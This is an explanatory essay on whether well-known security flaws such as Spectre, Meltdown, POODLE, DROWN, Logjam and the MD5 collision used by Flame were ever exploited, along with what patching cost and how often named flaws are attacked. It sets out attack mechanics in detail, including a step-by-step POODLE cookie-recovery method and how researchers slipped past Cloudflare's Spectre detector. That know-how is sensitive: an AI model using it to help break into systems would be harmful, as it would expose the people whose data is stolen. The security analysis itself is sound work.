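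The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* traced the exploit to CANVAS, a product for testers who break into clients' networks with permission, so it probably wasn't a criminal's work. The seller was Immunity, the company run by Dave Aitel, who had defended Badlock. Immunity had offered the exploit to some customers on 1 February 2018, less than a month after the flaws became public. Pirated copies of CANVAS had circulated in private chat groups since at least October 2020, so criminals could get a working tool without understanding Spectre. But The Record found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

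Companies well placed to notice attacks still reported none in August 2026. Intel said it had not observed a real attack on its processors using a new variant of Spectre. Schwarzl and Pedersen wrote in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that Cloudflare, which runs other companies' code on its servers, had found no sign of active exploitation in three years.

### Why a theft might go unnoticed

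Such an attack mostly reads memory and measures time, which ordinary programs do constantly. It need not change any of the victim's files, and its trace in the cache disappears as new data replaces the old. No antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged Voisin's sample before he wrote about it. If a thief later logs in with a password stolen this way, the victim may blame phishing.

A detector can easily miss a Spectre attack, as happened at Cloudflare. The company's Workers service runs small programs from tens of thousands of customers inside a single process, so Spectre could let one customer read another's data. After studying this risk in 2021, Cloudflare built a detector that monitors the processor's activity counters and moves suspicious programs into their own process. In research from 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl, Pedersen and their colleagues attacked the live service to read a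 secret they had planted in their own program. They read up to 12 bits per second with more than 99% accuracy, and the detector didn't stop them.

The detector failed for two reasons. It isolated a program only after the program's current run had finished, and the researchers could keep a run going for hours by sending it messages. It also measured wrong guesses relative to another kind of processor activity, which the attack's heavy network traffic had inflated, so the ratio looked normal. Cloudflare has since improved the detector and put hardware barriers between customers' data. The company found no exploitation over three years, but for part of that time it would probably have missed an attacker who used the same method.

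There may also be no earlier break-in to discover, because a Spectre or Meltdown attacker can rent space on the same cloud server as the victim. An attacker using the AMD flaws would have had to break in first.

Someone could also have used the flaws before the public knew of them. A year after the disclosure, The Daily Swig, a security news site, reported that three teams had found Meltdown independently and two had found Spectre. If several groups of academics and company researchers could find the flaws at about the same time, an intelligence agency might have found them too, though nobody has produced evidence that one did.

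### What the defences cost

The main defence against Meltdown already existed. Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology, one of Meltdown's discoverers, had developed it with colleagues to stop programs from locating the kernel in memory. They called it KAISER, and Linux adopted it as kernel page-table isolation. It removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's memory map, so a Meltdown attack has almost nothing to read.

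*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* explains why this slows a computer down. The processor now has to switch maps every time a program calls the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data, and switch back afterwards. These switches are rare in a program that mostly calculates and constant on a busy server.

Early tests of the patches showed slowdowns of 5% to 30%, according to The Daily Swig. A year later, most people it interviewed thought the fears had been exaggerated. Gruss said he and his colleagues had always expected most users to notice nothing. Werner Haas of Cyberus Technology, another discoverer, found no significant difference on his company's machines, including servers. Virtuozzo, which sells software for running containers, measured anything from no effect to a 10–15% slowdown.

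Some cloud companies lost much more performance. The security consultant Daniel Ayers saw losses closer to 30% than 5% on certain servers, and said that some providers had to turn the defences off to keep their systems working. Amazon and Microsoft hadn't published their own measurements, so the size of the slowdown was least clear for the companies it probably affected most. Early faults included problems that the first Spectre fixes caused on Microsoft servers within a week of the announcement.

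Grooten, who had recommended the patches in February 2018, wrote on Twitter in March that for most people and organisations the patches had always seemed likely to do more harm than the flaws. The slowdowns reported for home users were too small to support that claim. It is more plausible for a company that ran only its own trusted programs on a busy server, since it suffered the full slowdown and faced little risk of attack from another program on the same machine.

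In 2025, Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reported that Canonical and Intel would drop Spectre defences from the Ubuntu software that runs general calculations on Intel graphics chips, improving performance by up to 20%. Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) quotes Canonical's explanation that the kernel already defended against Spectre, so the extra layer no longer added enough security to justify the lost performance. Users who had removed the kernel's defences would get a warning.

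Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision. It shows that a defence people install in an emergency can stay for years after it has become mostly redundant. Canonical still relied on the kernel's defences when it removed the others, so the decision was not an admission that Spectre had been a false alarm.

### New variants and low ratings

Researchers have kept finding ways around the Spectre defences. In May 2025 The Hacker News reported that a team at ETH Zürich had found Branch Privilege Injection, which the team said affected all modern Intel processors. The next year *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan of MIT, described an attack on the defences against Spectre v2. Before the kernel relies on the processor's guessing mechanism, those defences clear or isolate whatever an attacker has trained it to guess. But a short gap remains between the clearing and the moment the kernel uses the mechanism.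 Trujillo and Yan timed a hardware interrupt (a signal that makes the processor briefly do something else) to fall in that gap, and used it to mislead the mechanism again.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack read 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy on an AMD Zen 2 processor with all of Linux's default Spectre v2 defences switched on. The attack found and read the password file in five of ten attempts.

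Neither chip maker treated this as an emergency. Intel said in *TONTOU* (2026) that the behaviour was related to problems its existing guidance already covered, and that it planned no further guidance. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) gave no severity rating and attributed the problem to the way Linux implements the defence. Linux has reportedly received a patch, according to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026). An attack this slow and unreliable doesn't justify alarm, but Intel's remark that it had seen no real-world attacks adds little reassurance, because such attacks are hard to detect.

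Even the original Meltdown has a CVSS base score of only 5.6, a medium rating far below the 9.0 for AMD's Masterkey or the 9.9 first given to the CUPS flaws. The score is lower because the attacker must already run code on the machine and can only read data, and because Meltdown's scorers rated the attack as complex. That last rating is hard to reconcile with Lipp and colleagues' results. A company that decided what to patch by score alone would have put Meltdown behind many flaws that gave attackers much less.

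Flaws that are rated low individually can also do more harm when an attacker combines them. VUSec, a research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined Spectre with L1TF, another processor flaw from 2018. Cloud companies had blocked L1TF attacks on older processors without removing the underlying defect. Kernel developers had left in place many code fragments that provided only half of what a normal Spectre attack needs, because the fragments seemed nearly harmless. Together, the defect and the fragments were enough to leak data on Google Cloud, including a web server's cryptographic key. VUSec says an attacker could find and steal such data from other customers within hours.

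Going by published rates, attacks have generally become slower since 2018. The 2021 figure comes from a Google demonstration quoted in Schneier on Security's *Exploiting Spectre Over the Internet* (2021).

| Attack | Setting | Rate | Time to read one megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, 2018 | Intel computer without the Meltdown patch | Up to 503 KB per second | 2 seconds |
| Spectre, 2018 | Laptop, before the Spectre defences | About 10 KB per second | Under 2 minutes |
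| Google's demonstration, 2021 | Web page in Chrome 88 | 1 KB per second | 17 minutes |
| TONTOU, 2026 | AMD computer with Linux's default defences | 5.47 bytes per second | 2 days |
| Cloudflare's test, published 2026 | Live cloud service with a detector | Up to 12 bits per second | Nearly 8 days |

The methods and machines differ too much to say how much of the decline is due to the defences. A low rate can still be enough to steal an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. At the TONTOU rate, reading a key of that length takes about six seconds once the attacker knows where it is, though finding it takes longer. The Cloudflare attack has even become faster since 2021, when an earlier version managed only 120 bits per hour.

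### Was the alarm excessive, or did patching work?

The lack of documented attacks has two obvious explanations. Attackers may never have wanted to use these flaws, in which case the warnings exaggerated the danger, or they may have been stopped because the industry patched so many computers so quickly. Either way, there would be patches and few or no attacks, so counting attacks can't show which explanation is right.

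Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, thought attackers had "easier pickings elsewhere". When The Daily Swig put this view to Gruss for its review, he fully agreed about Spectre. But he said Meltdown was so trivial to exploit that real attacks would have followed if nobody had patched it.

He had a reason to stress the danger of Meltdown, since he had helped to discover it and develop the defence. But he had also co-written the Spectre paper, so he was playing down his own work when he called that attack esoteric. The technical evidence supports his distinction. Meltdown was about fifty times faster in the original papers, and attackers didn't need to adapt it to each victim's software. A criminal could have rented a cheap container and used one program to read the memory of everyone else on the server.

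Gruss is less convincing about home computers. As with the AMD flaws, malware already running on a home computer has simpler ways to steal from its owner. Grooten's argument that most criminals don't want to read memory applies to both Spectre and Meltdown on these machines. If nobody had patched Meltdown, it would probably have led to thefts from shared servers, perhaps serious ones, rather than a wave of infected laptops.

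The timing of events is also more informative about Spectre than about Meltdown. Attackers used Heartbleed within about a day and SambaCry within about a week. Operating system developers had been working on Meltdown defences in secret since the summer of 2017 and had versions ready or nearly ready when the news broke, so attackers had little time while most computers were exposed. The absence of early attacks therefore can't show that attackers weren't interested in Meltdown. Spectre was harder to fix, and defences kept failing. Immunity needed less than a month to build an exploit, and criminals later had pirated copies. SecurityWeek reported in 2021 that many devices probably remained vulnerable, partly because the patches slowed the devices down. Ordinary criminals therefore had the tools and targets to exploit Spectre if they had found it attractive.

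Computers that never received the patches could provide better evidence. If investigators examined enough of them and found no attacks, patching couldn't explain the lack of documented victims. To detect thefts, they could plant secrets. A researcher could rent many cloud servers, switch off the defences on some, and keep a unique password in each server's memory without ever writing it to a disk or sending it over a network. If anyone later tried to log in with one of those passwords, the researcher would know it had been stolen from memory. More thefts from the undefended servers would suggest that patching had been preventing attacks. If nobody used a password from either group, the threat was probably small, though a careful spy might avoid the trap.

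Captured malware that tried Meltdown and gave up on patched computers would be more direct evidence, because it would show both that someone wanted to use the flaw and that the defence had stopped them. None of the samples from early 2018 clearly fits this description, but they date from the first month, and the researchers who built defences had good reason to hope that criminals would lose interest after that.

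People deciding whether to patch in January 2018 couldn't wait for evidence of real attacks. They knew that an ordinary program could read almost everything in an Intel computer's memory at hundreds of kilobytes per second, and that there was a defence most users would hardly notice. Patching Meltdown was the right decision on those facts, even if no attacker would have used the attack. The case for adopting every later Spectre defence is weaker, because the attacks are harder and the slowdowns add up. That case depends heavily on whether strangers can run code on the machine.

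## Attacks on web encryption that stayed in the laboratory, and one that did not

Between 2011 and 2016, researchers published a series of named attacks on web encryption, including BEAST, POODLE, Logjam, DROWN and Sweet32. Like Spectre and Meltdown after them, these attacks worked in the laboratory but have no documented victims. A weakness in the MD5 hash function also looked academic at first, but spies eventually used it to forge a Microsoft signature.

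TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website whose address begins with https. It stops people along the route, such as another customer on a café's Wi-Fi, from reading or altering the traffic, and it lets the browser check that it has reached the real site. Most of the attacks in this section were meant to steal a session cookie, a short secret that a site gives the browser when a user logs in. The browser sends the cookie back with every request, so anyone who copies it can act as that user without knowing the password. TLS replaced an older protocol called SSL, but browsers and servers kept supporting both for many years.

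### POODLE, one byte at a time

Three Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, in October 2014. The protocol was then nearly 18 years old. According to Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014), nearly all browsers still supported it, and they retried failed connections with older protocols because some faulty servers couldn't handle the newer ones. An attacker who blocked the first attempts could therefore force a modern browser and a modern server to use SSL 3.0.

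The attack works on a common way of encrypting data in blocks, usually of 16 bytes, called cipher block chaining (CBC). Before encrypting each block, the browser combines it with the previous encrypted block using XOR, an operation on bits that cancels itself out when applied twice. The server reverses this when it decrypts block number i:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here P is the original text, C is the encrypted text, D is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ is XOR.

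The browser also adds an authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute without the key, so the server can detect tampering. It then adds padding to fill the last block. In SSL 3.0 the authentication code doesn't cover the padding. If the padding fills a whole block, the server checks only that the last byte is 15, the number of padding bytes before it.

Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, turned this missing check into a way to read a cookie:

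1. The victim opens a web page containing the attacker's script. The script makes the browser send a request to the site where the victim is logged in, and the browser attaches the cookie.
2. The script picks the length of the web address and of the request's body so that the padding fills the last block and the first unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block.
3. On the network, the attacker replaces the padding block with a copy of that earlier block and passes the request on.
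4. The server decrypts the copy as if it were padding. If the last byte comes out as 15, the server discards the block, finds the authentication code intact and accepts the request. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the script sends another.

The last byte can have 256 values, and it changes from one request to the next because the encryption does. On average, the server accepts one request in 256. When it does, the attacker knows that the copied block, once decrypted and combined with the block now in front of it, ended in 15. The attacker can see both encrypted blocks that matter, the one in front of the copy (Cₙ₋₁) and the one in front of the original (Cᵢ₋₁), and can work out the cookie's byte:

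last byte of Pᵢ = 15 ⊕ last byte of Cₙ₋₁ ⊕ last byte of Cᵢ₋₁

If those two encrypted bytes are 147 and 200, for example, the answer is 84, the letter T.

The script then shortens the address by one character and lengthens the body by one, which moves the cookie's next byte to the end of the block. Recovering a 16-byte cookie takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests on average, or about seven minutes at ten requests a second.

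To exploit the flaw, however, an attacker must be able to alter the victim's traffic, for example from a shared wireless network, and must get a script into the victim's browser. The script can come from a malicious site or from any unencrypted page, where the attacker can insert it by altering the traffic. The victim must be logged in and stay online while the script sends its requests, and both the browser and the server must accept SSL 3.0.

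These conditions kept the reaction fairly calm. Cryptography Engineering (2014) called POODLE bad but "not another Heartbleed", and experts quoted by SecurityWeek thought it was less serious because the attack was hard to carry out. They were right, since exploiting Heartbleed required no such conditions.

### What the other attacks required

One of POODLE's discoverers, Thai Duong, had already presented a similar attack, BEAST, in 2011. He and Juliano Rizzo planned to use it to steal a PayPal cookie on stage at a conference in Buenos Aires (The Register, 2011). In TLS 1.0, the browser combines the first block of a new message with the last encrypted block of the previous one, which an eavesdropper has already seen. An attacker can therefore test a guess about an earlier block by making the browser encrypt a new block built from that guess and checking whether the two encrypted blocks match.

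Guessing a whole block this way is hopeless because it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values (Tor Project, *Tor and the BEAST SSL attack*). In *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas*, Duong and Rizzo (2011) made guessing practical by shifting the request until a block contained only one unknown byte. The attacker then needs at most 256 guesses per byte, and 128 on average.

Sweet32 exploits coincidences. Its target, an old cipher called 3DES, works on blocks of only 8 bytes. After a browser has encrypted 2³² blocks (32 gigabytes) with one key, there is about a 39% chance that two encrypted blocks are identical. When blocks i and j match, the inputs to the cipher must have matched too, so

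Pᵢ = Pⱼ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

If block j is a part of the request that the attacker already knows and block i is part of the cookie, this reveals the cookie. Most matches involve two blocks the attacker already knows, so the attack needs far more than 32 gigabytes.

DROWN uses a server's support for the older SSL 2.0 protocol to decrypt connections made with modern TLS. The attacker records modern connections, alters the encrypted keys in them and sends the results to the server as SSL 2.0 messages. The server's replies gradually reveal one of those keys. This works if both protocols use the same private key, even when the SSL 2.0 service runs on a different machine, such as an email server. The victim's browser never has to use SSL 2.0.

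In Logjam, an attacker tricks the browser and server into using the short keys that US export rules required in the 1990s, then breaks those keys.

The attack requirements below come from Duong and Rizzo, Möller and colleagues, and three later papers: *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) for Logjam, *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016), and *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* (Bhargavan and Leurent, 2016) for Sweet32. The last column follows *Named vulnerabilities and their practical impact* (hannob, 2018), a list kept by the journalist Hanno Böck and last changed in December 2021. He counts an attack as real only if it succeeded without the system owner's consent and someone has publicly described it in plausible detail.

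| Attack | What the attacker needs | Reported cost | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, 2011 | To read the victim's traffic and add text to requests from the victim's browser | 128 guesses per byte on average | No |
| POODLE, 2014 | To alter traffic and run a script in the browser; SSL 3.0 on both sides | 256 requests per byte on average | No |
| Logjam, 2015 | To alter traffic; a server that accepts export keys | A week of preparation, then about 70 seconds per connection | No, though many suspect a state of using a related method |
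| DROWN, 2016 | About 1,000 recorded connections; a server key also used for SSL 2.0 | 40,000 connections to the server, then under 8 hours and $440 of rented computing | No |
| Sweet32, 2016 | To read traffic and run a script in the browser; a very long connection using 3DES | About 785 gigabytes of traffic over 38 hours | No |

Some of these figures make the attacks look more practical than they were. Bhargavan and Leurent recovered their cookie in 30.5 hours, faster than expected, but they used a developers' edition of Firefox that sent 1,500 large requests a second over one connection. The cryptographer David Wong wrote in *About Sweet32* (2016) that he had never reached the 2,000 a second they reported for smaller requests, and that he couldn't imagine the attack being practical outside a laboratory. BEAST was also slow against long cookies, taking at least half an hour for those of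 more than 1,000 characters, according to a report carried in Schneier on Security's *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against SSL 3.0/TLS 1.0*.

DROWN was the most dangerous of the five. It didn't require a script in the victim's browser, and 33% of all https servers were vulnerable. A faster version, which exploited a bug in OpenSSL, took under a minute on a single processor core, and 26% of servers were vulnerable to it. But the attacker could expect to decrypt only about one in 1,000 recorded connections and couldn't choose which. In Dark Reading's *SSL Drowns in Yet Another Serious Security Flaw*, Ivan Ristic of Qualys said that DROWN was cheap to use against high-value targets, and the security researcher Dan Kaminsky called it "not apocalyptic".

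Criminals had little reason to learn these attacks. Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's encryption at Google, explained in ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011) that someone who can already alter a victim's traffic has easier options, such as keeping the victim on an unencrypted version of a site. Bartlett made the same argument about Badlock five years later. The attacks also don't scale well, because a thief has to get onto each victim's network to steal one cookie, whereas a phishing email can reach thousands of people.

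### Did a state use the Logjam method?

Neither objection applies to an intelligence agency that already taps internet cables and wants to read the traffic of millions of people. Logjam's discoverers suspected that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using the same mathematics to do this.

Logjam attacks Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. In an example with small numbers, both sides publicly agree on the prime number 23 and the base 5. One side secretly picks 6 and sends 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. The other secretly picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder when 5¹⁵ is divided by 23. The first side then raises 19 to the power 6, and the second raises 8 to the power 15. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but has to work out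 the 6 or the 15 to get the secret. With a prime hundreds of digits long, this is extremely hard.

But most of the work depends only on the prime. Someone who does that work once can then fairly quickly break each connection that uses the same prime, and many servers share a few standard primes because suitable ones take a lot of work to generate. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on each of the two most popular 512-bit primes, which were used by 92% of the popular websites that still accepted export keys. After that, they could break individual connections in a median of 70 seconds.

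Most servers used 1,024-bit primes, which the team couldn't break. In 2015 it estimated that a machine able to break one such prime a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2019 it had cut the estimate to about $13 million, but warned that its figures for the computing work could be off by a factor of ten. Breaking one common prime would let a listener decrypt traffic to about 66% of servers for one major type of virtual private network (VPN), which companies use to connect offices and staff. The listener could also decrypt traffic to 26% of servers that use SSH, the standard tool for remote administration. The listener wouldn't have to alter any traffic, force anyone onto weak keys or get a script into a browser.

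Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA could decrypt some VPN traffic by listening passively. Its system collected the opening messages from both sides of a connection, sent them to powerful computers and got a key back. Two of the researchers, J. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger, argued in *How is NSA breaking so much crypto?* (Freedom to Tinker, 2015) that attacking Diffie-Hellman would require exactly this data, while breaking the cipher that encrypts the traffic would not. The agency could also afford such an attack, as the US budget for code-breaking and related work was $10.5 billion in 2012.

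Adrian and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove their explanation. The leaked documents also mention an "implant", secretly installed in a router, that allowed decryption by other means. They replied that the implant worked without the opening messages, so the system that collected those messages was probably a different one. This is good circumstantial evidence, and their explanation is the most convincing one published, but no leaked document confirms it. Böck was therefore right to write "No" for Logjam and add an asterisk.

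### Clearing out old cryptography

Cryptographers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years. Phillip Rogaway described the one behind BEAST in 1995, and Gregory Bard published papers in 2004 and 2006 on how it affected SSL. OpenSSL had a countermeasure, but its manual said it was "usually safe" to use an option that turned it off. Duong and Rizzo thought people had ignored Bard's warnings because he hadn't shown a working exploit.

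Bhargavan and Leurent describe why such warnings fail. Software makers reason that an old cipher is better than no encryption if the other side supports nothing newer, and that a theoretical attack may not apply to the way a protocol uses the cipher or may need too much computing power. They therefore tend to keep old ciphers until someone demonstrates an attack. In 1996, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier wrote that their attacks on SSL 2.0 would stop mattering once servers no longer accepted it. Twenty years later, Aviram and colleagues found 6 million https servers that still accepted it.

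The demonstrations eventually led developers to remove weak encryption. After DROWN, OpenSSL made it impossible to set up a server that was vulnerable to the attack. After Logjam, the main browsers began to reject short keys. SSL 3.0 and a cipher called RC4, both widely used before researchers attacked them, fell out of favour. Because of Sweet32, OpenSSL planned to disable 3DES by default in its next major version, and Apple dropped it from icloud.com.

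Defending against these attacks could break things, though. Google tried a known defence against BEAST in Chrome but had to withdraw it because some servers mishandled it. When Sweet32 came out, browser makers were unwilling to drop 3DES outright, since about 1% of their connections still used it and too many sites would have stopped working. Servers also kept 3DES and RC4 for people on Windows XP, which supported the modern cipher AES only with an optional update.

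Avoiding one weak cipher could also mean relying on another. Langley noted that BEAST didn't affect Google's servers, which had long preferred RC4. Researchers then published increasingly effective attacks on RC4, so in February 2015 Firefox began offering it only as a last resort. RC4's share of Firefox's encrypted connections fell from 20.4% to 0.2%, while 3DES rose from 0.15% to 1.81%. The next year, Sweet32 showed that 3DES was weak too. But about nine-tenths of the connections that stopped using RC4 switched to AES, so most users ended up better protected.

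Nobody seems to have added up the hours that administrators spent on all this, but the work was probably worthwhile, even if no criminal would ever have used POODLE or BEAST. DROWN and Logjam showed that an old protocol or key length can endanger people who never choose to use it, and attacks on old cryptography keep getting easier. The US government meant export keys to be weak enough for the NSA to break. By 2015 a group of academics could break them after a week of preparation, and by 2017 the preparation took about two days. Turning off SSL 3.0 also stopped any later attack that depended on it.

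This is a reason to retire old cryptography on a schedule. Nobody needs to drop other work the day an attack gets a name. Most organisations could have waited a few weeks to deal with POODLE or Sweet32 with little harm. But without the publicity, many would probably have waited years, as they had after the earlier academic warnings.

### From MD5 collisions to Flame

The history of MD5 shows what can happen when old cryptography stays in use where nobody is checking. MD5 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 128 bits. A certificate authority signs a certificate's fingerprint rather than the certificate itself, so if two certificates have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is valid for the other.

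In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published such a match, called a collision, in *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD*. The two colliding inputs were meaningless data that differed in only a few bits, so the result didn't yet let anyone impersonate a website. Finding the first collisions took about an hour on a large IBM computer, but in 2006 Vlastimil Klíma needed under a minute on a notebook. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how to start with two different texts of the attacker's choice and add data to both until their fingerprints matched.

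Stevens and a larger team used this in 2008 to forge a certificate authority, as they described in *MD5 considered harmful today*. They prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint. One was an ordinary certificate for a website they controlled, and the other let its holder issue certificates for any site. They bought the ordinary one from RapidSSL, a commercial authority that still used MD5, after predicting the serial number and time that RapidSSL would put in it. They then copied RapidSSL's signature to the other certificate, and browsers accepted it. The computation took a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles a day or two. To prevent abuse, the team gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past.

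RapidSSL's owner, VeriSign, quickly stopped using MD5 for those certificates. Microsoft said in an advisory the same day that the work didn't significantly increase the risk to customers, because the researchers had withheld the method.

In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Microsoft found that parts of it had a valid Microsoft signature. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) traced the signature to a service that issued licensing certificates to business customers and still used MD5. On Windows XP, a certificate from this service could sign software as issued. Windows Vista and later versions would have rejected it because of a restriction written into the certificate, so Flame's makers used an MD5 collision to produce a certificate without the restriction. An infected computer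 could then pose as Microsoft's update service and install Flame on other machines on its network.

Stevens examined the forged certificate and concluded that its makers had used a collision method different from the published ones. They evidently had skilled cryptographers of their own, so withholding the 2008 method wouldn't have stopped them. The Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. Neither government confirmed this, but an ordinary criminal group is unlikely to have managed the cryptography.

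Flame's makers also had to intercept traffic, the same condition that made POODLE and Badlock look impractical. They could do it because they already had an infected computer inside the network, and each additional computer was valuable enough to justify the effort. Breaking MD5 also offered a much larger reward than POODLE, which could give an attacker one person's cookie that the site might cancel the next day. A forged Microsoft signature could deceive Windows computers anywhere until Microsoft discovered it. An attacker seeking that reward could justify spending years on the problem, while the cost of the computation fell and Microsoft's licensing service kept using MD5.

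A single case can't prove that these are the features that matter, but they suggest that breaking a common 1,024-bit prime is the laboratory attack we should most suspect has been used in secret. It would also take a state's resources, would expose millions of connections and has become cheaper over time. If an agency did it, there might never be any public evidence. Investigators learned about the MD5 forgery because Flame left files on its victims' computers, whereas someone who records encrypted traffic and decrypts it elsewhere leaves nothing there to find.

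## How often named flaws are used in attacks, and when vendors were right to doubt them

Hanno Böck, who publishes as hannob, wondered how many famous vulnerabilities anyone had used. He listed 34 named vulnerabilities and attacks from 2009 to 2018 and found documented attacks for nine of them, or 26%. The list includes flaws unrelated to encryption as well as encryption flaws such as POODLE, DROWN and Sweet32, which he marks as unused.

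Three of the nine are Heartbleed, Shellshock and SambaCry. The others are Slowloris (a way to tie up a web server by holding connections open), Drupalgeddon and Drupalgeddon 2 (flaws in Drupal, software for running websites), ImageTragick (a flaw in an image-processing program), Dirty COW (a flaw in the Linux kernel) and EternalBlue (a flaw in Windows file sharing).

The rate differed sharply by type of flaw. Eighteen of the 34 entries concern encryption or the certificates that support it, and Böck found no confirmed attack using any of them. Attackers used nine of the other 16, or just over half.

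Attackers can exploit eight of the nine flaws directly over a network. Automated attacks using Drupalgeddon began within seven hours. The exception, Dirty COW, only gives more control to someone who can already run a program on the machine. Attackers got around that by using Drupalgeddon 2 to break into web servers and then Dirty COW to take them over.

Attackers used a smaller share of the 16 flaws listed with a logo than of the 18 listed without one. The comparison is rough because Böck left out logos with unclear licences, so some of the 18 may have logos too.

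Böck argues that someone would have documented any widely used attack, but accepts that the list may omit targeted ones. It also stops at 2018.

The selection is a bigger problem than the age. Böck warns that he may turn away attacks that got too little attention or were "a pure marketing stunt", which keeps out some of the most overhyped cases. Some other flaws are famous because of the attacks. EternalBlue was the NSA's own name for its exploit, and most people heard of it only after the WannaCry worm used it. The line between branded and unbranded flaws is also unclear. The IBM tester who told Axios that he rarely found branded flaws any more said he still found "boring old" MS17-010 all the time. But MS17-010 is Microsoft's number for the patch against EternalBlue.

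Only some of the newer named flaws are known to have been used in attacks. In 2025 attackers used ToolShell, a set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document servers, and React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites. Branch Privilege Injection and TONTOU, the processor attacks of 2025 and 2026, have no known victims.

### The share of all flaws that attackers use

The share used in attacks is far lower for all CVEs. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 until late October 2026. He counted a flaw as exploited if it appeared in CISA's catalogue or in a larger one kept by the security company VulnCheck. The share was 2.4% for 13 large American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and between 1.4% and 1.6% for the other groups of software makers.

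The share of flaws known to have been used in attacks depends on the catalogue. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), CISA's catalogue held 1,513 flaws and VulnCheck's held 4,599, or roughly 0.5% and 1.4% of the about 320,000 CVEs published by then. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used it.

The definition of exploitation makes an even larger difference. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* counts any exploitation that anyone has ever observed and puts the share of vulnerabilities exploited at about 6%. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017) compared earlier studies whose figures ranged from 1.3% to 73%.

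| What counts as exploited | Flaws covered | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's security products recognise an attack | 5,865 flaws, 2014–15 | 1.3% | Bullough and colleagues |
| CISA or VulnCheck lists the flaw | CVEs from January 2024 to March 2026 | 1.4–2.4%, depending on the maker | Mosk |
| Anyone has ever observed exploitation activity | All published flaws | About 6% | Cyentia |
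| Attackers use the flaw against the general public's computers | Popular Microsoft and Adobe products | 15% | Bullough and colleagues |
| A public archive contains exploit code | 55,914 flaws, 2005–14 | 27% | Bullough and colleagues |
| Exploit code exists, even if private or only rumoured | 13,765 flaws, 1991–2007 | 73% | Bullough and colleagues |

The two highest figures measure whether someone wrote an exploit. Researchers often write exploits to prove a point or earn a reward, so it is a mistake to quote these figures as the risk of attack.

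Even when attackers exploit a flaw, they rarely use it against many organisations. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a finding by Kenna, a security company, that only 6% of exploited flaws were ever used against more than one organisation in 100.

Böck's 26% is about 17 times the overall share in Mosk's data, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of a name, because Böck chose famous flaws in widely used software, while the CVE catalogue includes many flaws in obscure products. Before April 2026, about a third of the CVEs outside the 13 large organisations came from three bodies that specialise in small web applications and add-ons for the website software WordPress. Böck also counts Badlock once, although it had eight CVE numbers in Samba alone. A fair comparison would match each named flaw with unnamed ones of the same type, in equally popular software, published at the same time.

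It would also have to wait long enough for attacks to be reported. In Mosk's data, the first evidence of attacks on flaws from the 13 large organisations typically arrived on the day of publication. For Chinese products, mostly home routers and cameras, the median delay was 175 days. A router maker that dismissed a flaw as theoretical could therefore look right for months before the first report of an attack.

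### What raises the odds

A defender can start from the base rate of about 2% and adjust it for what is known about a particular flaw. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, used 49,599 flaws and Symantec's records of attacks to measure how much several kinds of evidence should change the estimate.

Attackers had used 2.1% of the flaws with no public exploit code and only 4.1% of those with a published proof of concept. But they had used 76% of the flaws whose exploits criminals were selling in kits. An exploit kit is a malicious website that checks each visitor's computer for known flaws and uses one to install malware. Sellers presumably chose exploits that worked and that customers would pay for, so a flaw's inclusion in a kit was much better evidence of its use in attacks than a researcher's demonstration was.

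The study covered only 114 flaws from such kits, and Symantec's records leave out hackers who target a single company. The result therefore applies to mass criminal attacks and is weak evidence about espionage.

Severity ratings were less useful. About one in five of the flaws that attackers used had a score below 6, and more than half of the flaws they did not use had a score of 6 or higher. Current scores have the same weakness. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that fixing every flaw with a score of 7 or higher means fixing over half of all published flaws.

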